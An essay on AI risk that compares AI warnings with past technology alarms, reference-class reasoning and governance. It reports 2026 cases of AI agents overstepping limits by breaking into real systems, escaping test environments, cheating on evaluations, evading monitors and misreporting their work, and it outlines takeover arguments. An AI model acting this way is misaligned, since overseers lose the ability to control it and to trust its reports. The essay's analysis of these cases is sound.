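In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope. Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, number in the hundreds of thousands, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a report on the European agency's first study of neglected warnings.

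Lead in petrol has a similar history. In 1924 several workers at an American plant making the new additive went mad and died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. Manufacturers replied that nobody had proved this, and most of the world's motorists burned leaded petrol for the next half-century. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on the episode. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of more than 800 million points, or two to three points per person. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

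Both of these warnings began with a few specialists, and most people took no notice. A historian who collects examples by looking for public panic will miss cases like these and conclude that warnings are less reliable than they are.

### Dangers that people averted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of CFCs. CHE (2013), an American network on health and the environment, cites a United Nations estimate that the agreement prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Most people have never noticed any harm from ozone loss, so someone who judged the warning only by what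 happened next might well call it a false alarm, as a 1994 book in the 88-case review did.

The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so in 2000 many computers would have behaved as if it were 1900. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and on 1 January very little went wrong. Sceptics noted that Italy and Russia had done far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answered that such countries depended less on old custom-built software, used products that foreign suppliers had already fixed, and could deal with small faults as they appeared. Some faults did get through. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

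Both sides may be partly right, since the bug was real and some of the spending was probably unnecessary. According to edie, the European agency considered studying Y2K later as a possible false alarm. Hansen and Tickner did not include it in their 88 cases.

People acted on the warnings about ozone and Y2K, as they did on Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons, so the absence of disaster cannot show whether the warnings were false. To find out, we have to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted. Chemists can answer that fairly clearly for ozone, but people still disagree about Y2K a quarter of a century later.

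### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on which past cases people count. All the numbers of cases here are invented.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that an event will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If it happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimate is (*s* + 1) divided by (*n* + 2). The added numbers keep the estimate above 0 and below 1, so we don't treat an event as impossible or certain after only a few trials.

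Suppose Anna counts 20 alarms about new consumer technologies and media, and finds that none came true. Laplace's rule gives her 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, as the chance that the next alarm will be true. Ben thinks most of her cases are irrelevant. He counts only the times when many of the people who understood a technology best warned that it could kill on a huge scale. He finds four such warnings, two of which came true, so the rule gives him 3/6, or 50 per cent.

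Anna and Ben disagree about the reference class, the group of past cases from which to estimate the new one. Their arithmetic is correct, and they could agree on all the historical facts. Anna could lower her estimate further, to 1/202 or about 0.5 per cent, by adding 180 false alarms about novels, bicycles and dance crazes, but she would learn nothing more about AI by doing so.

They would also need to agree on what counts as an alarm coming true, because quite a few past alarms meet the standard of serious harm to many people but none meet the standard of human extinction.

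The record of past alarms is only a starting point, because people can also study the technology itself. Suppose researchers get a test result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That result multiplies the odds of danger by five. Anna's estimate rises from 1/22 (odds of 1 to 21) to 5/26 (odds of 5 to 21), and Ben's rises from 1/2 (odds of 1 to 1) to 5/6 (odds of 5 to 1).

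| | Anna: 0 true alarms in 20 | Ben: 2 true alarms in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from past alarms | 4.5% | 50% |
| After evidence five times likelier if the danger is real | 19% | 83% |
| After evidence five times likelier if there is no danger | 0.9% | 17% |

One good piece of evidence changes Anna's estimate by a factor of between four and five in either direction. Several independent pieces would change it far more than her choice of cases. Laplace made a similar point about his most famous example, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who knew why it rises would be much more confident than the rule implies.

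### When a small chance is enough

Even if Anna is right, her figure is not very reassuring. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4.5 per cent chance of crashing. Precautions can be justified even against a danger that will probably prove a false alarm, if the harm would be great enough.

Precautions can do harm too, as Japan and Germany found when they shut down their reactors. Hansen and Tickner describe a clear case from January 1976, when a new strain of influenza made twelve American soldiers ill, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials halted the programme. The epidemic never came, but between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve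 disorder that can cause paralysis, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Some died, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that it would then take too long to distribute. If they were wrong, the country could have had most of the protection without the injuries.

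Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger and on its drawbacks. Suppose a one-year delay in developing some technology would postpone a medical treatment, and a million people would die as a result. If the delay lowered the chance of killing all eight billion people by half a percentage point, it would save 40 million lives on average and be well worth it. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average and do more harm than good. Someone who wants a delay therefore has to explain how it would make people safer, as well as how large the catastrophe could be.

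Thierer adds that people who have heard too many false warnings stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. This harm is difficult to include in such a sum, but it gives anyone who fears AI a reason to be careful about what they claim. In the story, though, the wolf eventually comes, and the villagers lose their sheep because they judged the last warning by the earlier ones.

Orben was wary of the precautionary principle because it neglects a technology's benefits. But she also saw a problem with waiting, drawing on David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that it is very hard to change. Collingridge therefore recommended choices that are easy to correct. Orben suggested that governments make provisional rules early and revise them as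 they see the results. This is a reasonable compromise between Thierer's approach and a ban, provided that people would survive the first serious mistake.

### What survivors cannot observe

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes the argument that no catastrophe on this scale has ever happened. The selection effect that complicates the record of nuclear war also applies here, because nobody would survive human extinction to observe it.

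If civilisations on 1,000 planets each invented 20 risky technologies, and each technology had a 5 per cent chance of wiping out its inventors, about 358 of the civilisations would survive all 20. If the chance were only 0.1 per cent, about 980 would survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would write that all 20 warnings of extinction were false, but they could not tell from this whether their ancestors had been safe or very lucky.

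Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could reason that there is nothing to explain, because he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. Most people find that absurd and think he should suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the risks were low. It isn't strong evidence in this example, because survival is 98 per cent likely at the lower risk and 36 per cent likely at the higher one, a ratio of less than three to one.

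The selection effect applies fully only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Smaller disasters would leave survivors, so if people had often expected AI to cause them and it never had, that record ought to be reassuring.

One objection is that people could use this reasoning to defend any prediction of doom. Someone who says that the next solar eclipse will end the world can also argue that earlier eclipses prove nothing, because people can only discuss the ones they survived. If past survival never counts against a warning, people might have to take every crank's warning seriously.

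The reply is that the selection effect removes one argument against a warning but adds none for it. The person who fears the eclipse still has to explain how the moon's shadow could kill anyone, and cannot. There is also often evidence that does not depend on human survival. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create something that would swallow the earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, including on dense, dead stars that would have been destroyed if the fear were right. Astronomers can still see those stars, which would be there even if no one on earth had survived.

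## How does AI differ from the technologies feared before?

Physicists could check the fear about the Large Hadron Collider against billions of years of cosmic rays. AI has no comparable record, so the evidence has to come from today's systems and from how they compare with older machines. The table compares today's systems with those machines on six features that affect how seriously to take a warning. "Early computers" are those of about 1945 to 1970.

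| | Industrial machinery | Early computers | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated mechanism of harm? | Yes: machines do the work for less | Yes, but for machines that did not yet exist | Yes: blast, fire and fallout | Yes: a damaged reactor releases radiation | Yes, though people dispute its later steps |
| Has any part of it happened? | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, in two cities, but no full-scale war | Yes, in a few accidents | The early steps only |
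| Who gives the warning? | Workers, then some economists | A few scientists | Physicists, including some who built the bomb | Mostly outsiders | Developers, independent researchers and much of the public |
| Do small failures teach before large ones? | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Yes | Disputed |
| Can people withdraw it? | In principle, at a cost | Yes, until they depend on it | Warheads yes, knowledge no | Yes | Company-run systems yes, published ones no |
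| Does it act by itself? | No | Only as programmed | No | No | Yes, while doing a task |

### How the harm would happen

A warning is easier to check if it specifies how the harm would happen. Lucy Deane could point to jagged asbestos particles under a microscope, whereas Mary Preston could only compare children's love of radio dramas to drinking. A warning with a specific mechanism can still be wrong, as Edward Teller's was about setting fire to the atmosphere, but his mechanism was clear enough for his colleagues to check by calculation.

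Warnings about AI describe two main ways it could cause harm. One is misuse, such as using AI to break into computers or design weapons. Misuse already happens on a limited scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

The other mechanism is loss of control. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding good results, so a system may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they intended. If it were also far more capable than people, it might gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. Researchers have often observed AI systems learning to pursue something unintended, but no system has taken lasting control of anything.

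### What AI systems did in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic faulted the models for what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them carry on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with plainer signs, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed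 the company was part of the exercise.

These incidents fell far short of a takeover. Each model was trying to complete the exercise the testers had set, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had other goals, hid what they did or worked with other copies. They were running without the public versions' safeguards. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated that the models could behave this badly. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

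AI agents have worked together in other cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the agents had set up a message board and begun researching ways to cheat. They were still trying to get a good score, but had organised themselves in a way nobody had asked for.

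AI models cheat often enough that researchers can measure it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December, covers more ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free some storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

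Across 25 such scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. Such large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on a developer's choices and is not an unavoidable result of ability. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million such tasks.

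Tests can exaggerate a problem by creating unusual temptations, so evidence from real work is valuable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about as many. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and overreach. The list cannot show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

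Some current systems could do serious damage if they acted this way outside a test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards turned off, found a way into a simulated company network where the testers had not deliberately put any weakness. To cause a catastrophe, though, a system would probably also have to plan over months, acquire money and computers, and keep people from noticing or stopping it. No test or incident has shown a system doing all of this.

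### AI that does AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing better machines. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability, which it calls experimental research taste. It set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The AI system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same separate AI agent always wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems in the same way. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

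The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing and an AI system needs 20, the system has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow 256-fold in two more years.

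There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months without speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found none whose main component was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than AI. The tasks were also unusually easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multipliers of two earlier models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

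TasteVal does not measure whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer in *TASTE*, which uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with experienced researchers' preferences 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its typical date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small, tidy tasks carries over to the much larger experiments that leading companies run. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can speed up some AI research, but it cannot show that the process would sustain itself.

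### Who warns, and why

Companies have usually played down the dangers of what they sell. IBM reassured people about "electronic brains", and makers of leaded petrol said nobody had proved it harmful. In May 2023, however, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The closest precedent is Szilard, who helped start the atomic bomb project and in 1945 organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan.

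Luccioni and LaCroix think AI companies' warnings about AI serve as marketing, and call this an inverted moral panic. They add that the same companies ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. Strict rules on AI can also burden small rivals more than large companies, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of the warnings.

One way to test the suspicion that a company's warnings about AI are marketing is to check whether it gives up anything because of the danger it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A delay like this costs money and helps competitors,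 so it is hard to explain as marketing alone.

Anthropic may not have given up much by delaying the training, however. It chose how long the delay would last and continued its smaller-scale research, and a reputation for caution can attract customers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The decision is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than of a large improvement in safety.

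Many other people who have warned about AI had nothing to sell. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote before an AI industry existed, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. People who offer reassurance can have financial motives too, as Marc Andreessen does.

AI companies' claims are hard to check because the companies control much of the evidence. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures. By September the company thought the models were misaligned and regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. Outsiders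 have sometimes found problems first. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to swap test answers, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who then kept finding websites where agents had gathered. Companies seem to talk more readily about future dangers than about present failures, which fits these cases better than the idea that they are advertising a dangerous product.

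### What experts and the public think

Surveys show that worry about AI extends far beyond the companies building it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the question.

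Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The typical specialist said 3 per cent and the typical superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting events at most a few years ahead, so nobody knows how well they can predict events decades away.

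The public is more uneasy than the experts about AI in general. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 15 per cent of experts. These answers include worries about jobs, false information and loneliness, so they do not measure how many people expect a catastrophe. The 2023 survey did ask directly about extinction by AI, and nearly half of Americans called it likely, but people can agree with such a statement without having thought much about it.

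Greater worry about AI does not come with greater expectations of it. According to Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Anthropic's staff are not neutral. Outside experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 typically gave 2050 as the year when AI will outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it happens this century. They answered before that autumn's mathematical results, which surprised many forecasters.

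### Do small failures come first?

Boilers burst one at a time, so engineers could learn from each accident, but governments can't learn how to survive a full-scale nuclear war that way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, expects AI to be more like boilers because systems will probably "fail in not extinction-level ways before they fail in extinction-level ways", and people will learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail.

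The events of 2026 partly support Shah. After the break-ins, Anthropic added tests, improved monitoring and set stricter rules for outside testers. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 per cent.

But Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, whereas an engineer who finds a cracked boiler plate knows much more clearly what to replace. Anthropic thinks newer training methods reduced the biased reasoning, and has some evidence for this. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave if they knew the harm was real.

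### Can people withdraw it?

Germany closed its nuclear reactors and Japan turned its own off, though this caused other problems in both countries. A company can withdraw an AI system even more quickly if the system runs only on the company's own computers. But it cannot recall a system once it has published the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Published weights are more like the knowledge of how to build a bomb than like a warhead, because anyone may have copied them and a copy works as well as the original.

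Even a system that a company controls becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it. If hospitals and banks came to rely on it, turning it off might do more immediate harm than leaving it on. Wiener's problem also remains, because an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it.

### Does it act by itself?

Unlike a power loom, a warhead or a reactor, an AI agent can try one method after another to complete a task. A loom repeats one motion, and a warhead does nothing until someone launches it. A reactor can run out of control, but it does not try a different method when operators intervene.

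Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains why people disagree about calling AI systems autonomous. Engineers use the word for any machine that works without direct human intervention, while many philosophers reserve it for beings that set the rules they live by and can answer for what they do. Spiegel thinks no current AI is known to be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, but adds that learning systems are more independent than automatons such as coffee machines, so the boundary is fluid.

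The danger does not depend on AI being an agent in the philosophers' sense. Claude needed only a task, some skill and too little restraint to break into a company, not goals of its own. But Luccioni and LaCroix warn that describing AI as an independent agent can hide the people responsible for it. People built the faulty test and chose to run it without safeguards. The break-ins required failures in both the model and its surroundings, and Anthropic accepts that they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

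### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world greatly but over decades, roughly as electricity did. They count both electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

They distinguish inventing something from making it useful and getting people to adopt it. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, turning it into a good legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion. Diffusion is often the slowest step. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little. Most of the benefit came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

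Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence by itself gives a machine power. They argue that people are powerful largely because of their tools, and can use AI as another tool. People can control AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. A system that disastrously misread its instructions would probably do badly at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse". They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

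Competition could make AI spread much faster than electricity did. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* cites the profits at stake and the race between the United States and China, either of which might lead a government to remove obstacles. AI also reaches users through computers and phones they already own, whereas electricity needed new wires.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well enough, but nobody specifies the system's goals or can read them from the numbers afterwards. They compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but people ended up liking sweetness and invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect an AI's goals to differ just as unpredictably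 from its training targets.

They then argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goals would have reasons to take resources people need, and would succeed. They do not claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves the champion will make. They also think people would have only one chance, because safety methods tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one able to defeat everyone. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere.

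The claim about unknown goals is easier to defend than the rest. A goal that differs from what people wanted may still be harmless, and today's systems often learn human preferences quite well. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start equal, whereas people start with control of the factories, the electricity and the law. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could gain these by persuading, paying or deceiving people. They may be right, but that depends on how much a greater-than-human intelligence can achieve, and nobody has evidence from experience about that.

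### What 2026 adds to each view

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI has had little measurable effect on the labour market as a whole, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The causes of the break-ins also fit their account, since ordinary precautions would have prevented them. Anthropic also found that its newer monitoring would have blocked the same behaviour.

Other events fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better. Developers found serious misbehaviour that they had neither intended nor predicted and could not fully explain afterwards, which supports the book's premise that developers don't know exactly what they are making. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came years before most forecasters expected it, which supports the premise that AI's abilities can grow very quickly. These events do not show that a more capable system would try to take control or could do so.

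In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people had adopted their view because of a disappointing product, GPT-5. They asked how good the earlier evidence was if a single release could change someone's mind about the future of AI. The same caution applies to anyone who has adopted the opposite view because of a single proof.

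The two sides' most useful disagreement is about AI research. Hospitals and law firms adopt tools slowly, but an AI company can start using a new system on the day it finishes training. If such systems made research much faster, AI could become extremely powerful before most of the economy had adopted it, and slow adoption would offer little protection. If experiments and computer chips still limited the pace of research, progress would be more gradual and people would have time to adapt. TasteVal gives some evidence for each possibility, since the models used computing more and more efficiently while their final results improved at a steady pace.

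### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Many people who take the danger seriously look to nuclear policy for a model. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that countries don't divert peaceful nuclear programs to military use. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras.

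The nuclear arms race is a good comparison for the race to develop AI. Each side in the Cold War built more weapons because it feared the other would get ahead, and AI companies and governments now give the same reason for moving quickly. A country that slows down alone may give a rival the lead. An agreement can solve this problem, but only if each side can check that the others are keeping to it.

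Inspectors might be able to check on AI development because the largest training runs use many thousands of advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that hold them use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are being used for, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

Tracking chips would be a less reliable way to control AI than tracking uranium and plutonium is to control nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount will not change much. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as methods improve, so any limit on chips would soon be out of date. Companies also use the same chips for harmless work. And a thief can copy a finished model without anyone noticing that something is missing, which is impossible with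 plutonium. Even with scarce materials to track, the IAEA failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991.

The danger from AI is also much less visible. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, and instruments around the world can detect an underground nuclear test. A dangerous training run would produce no seismic signal, and experts might disagree about whether the resulting model was dangerous at all. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the term "AI" itself has too many meanings for any law governing it to work. A treaty could avoid this problem by covering something narrower, such as training runs above a certain size, though the limit would need constant revision.

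Narayanan and Kapoor object to the goal of limiting advanced AI to a few approved organisations, because those organisations would hold enormous power and a failure at one of them would affect everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no organisation should build a superintelligence, approved or not.

An agreement on AI is in one respect easier to reach than one on nuclear weapons, because a government that built an AI it could not control would endanger its own people first, whereas an atomic bomb is a weapon its builder can control. Leaders who believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever their rivals did. Those who did not would probably keep racing, so inspectors may matter less than agreement about the danger. Even with Hiroshima as evidence of the danger, countries did not agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, when five of them had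 already tested a bomb.
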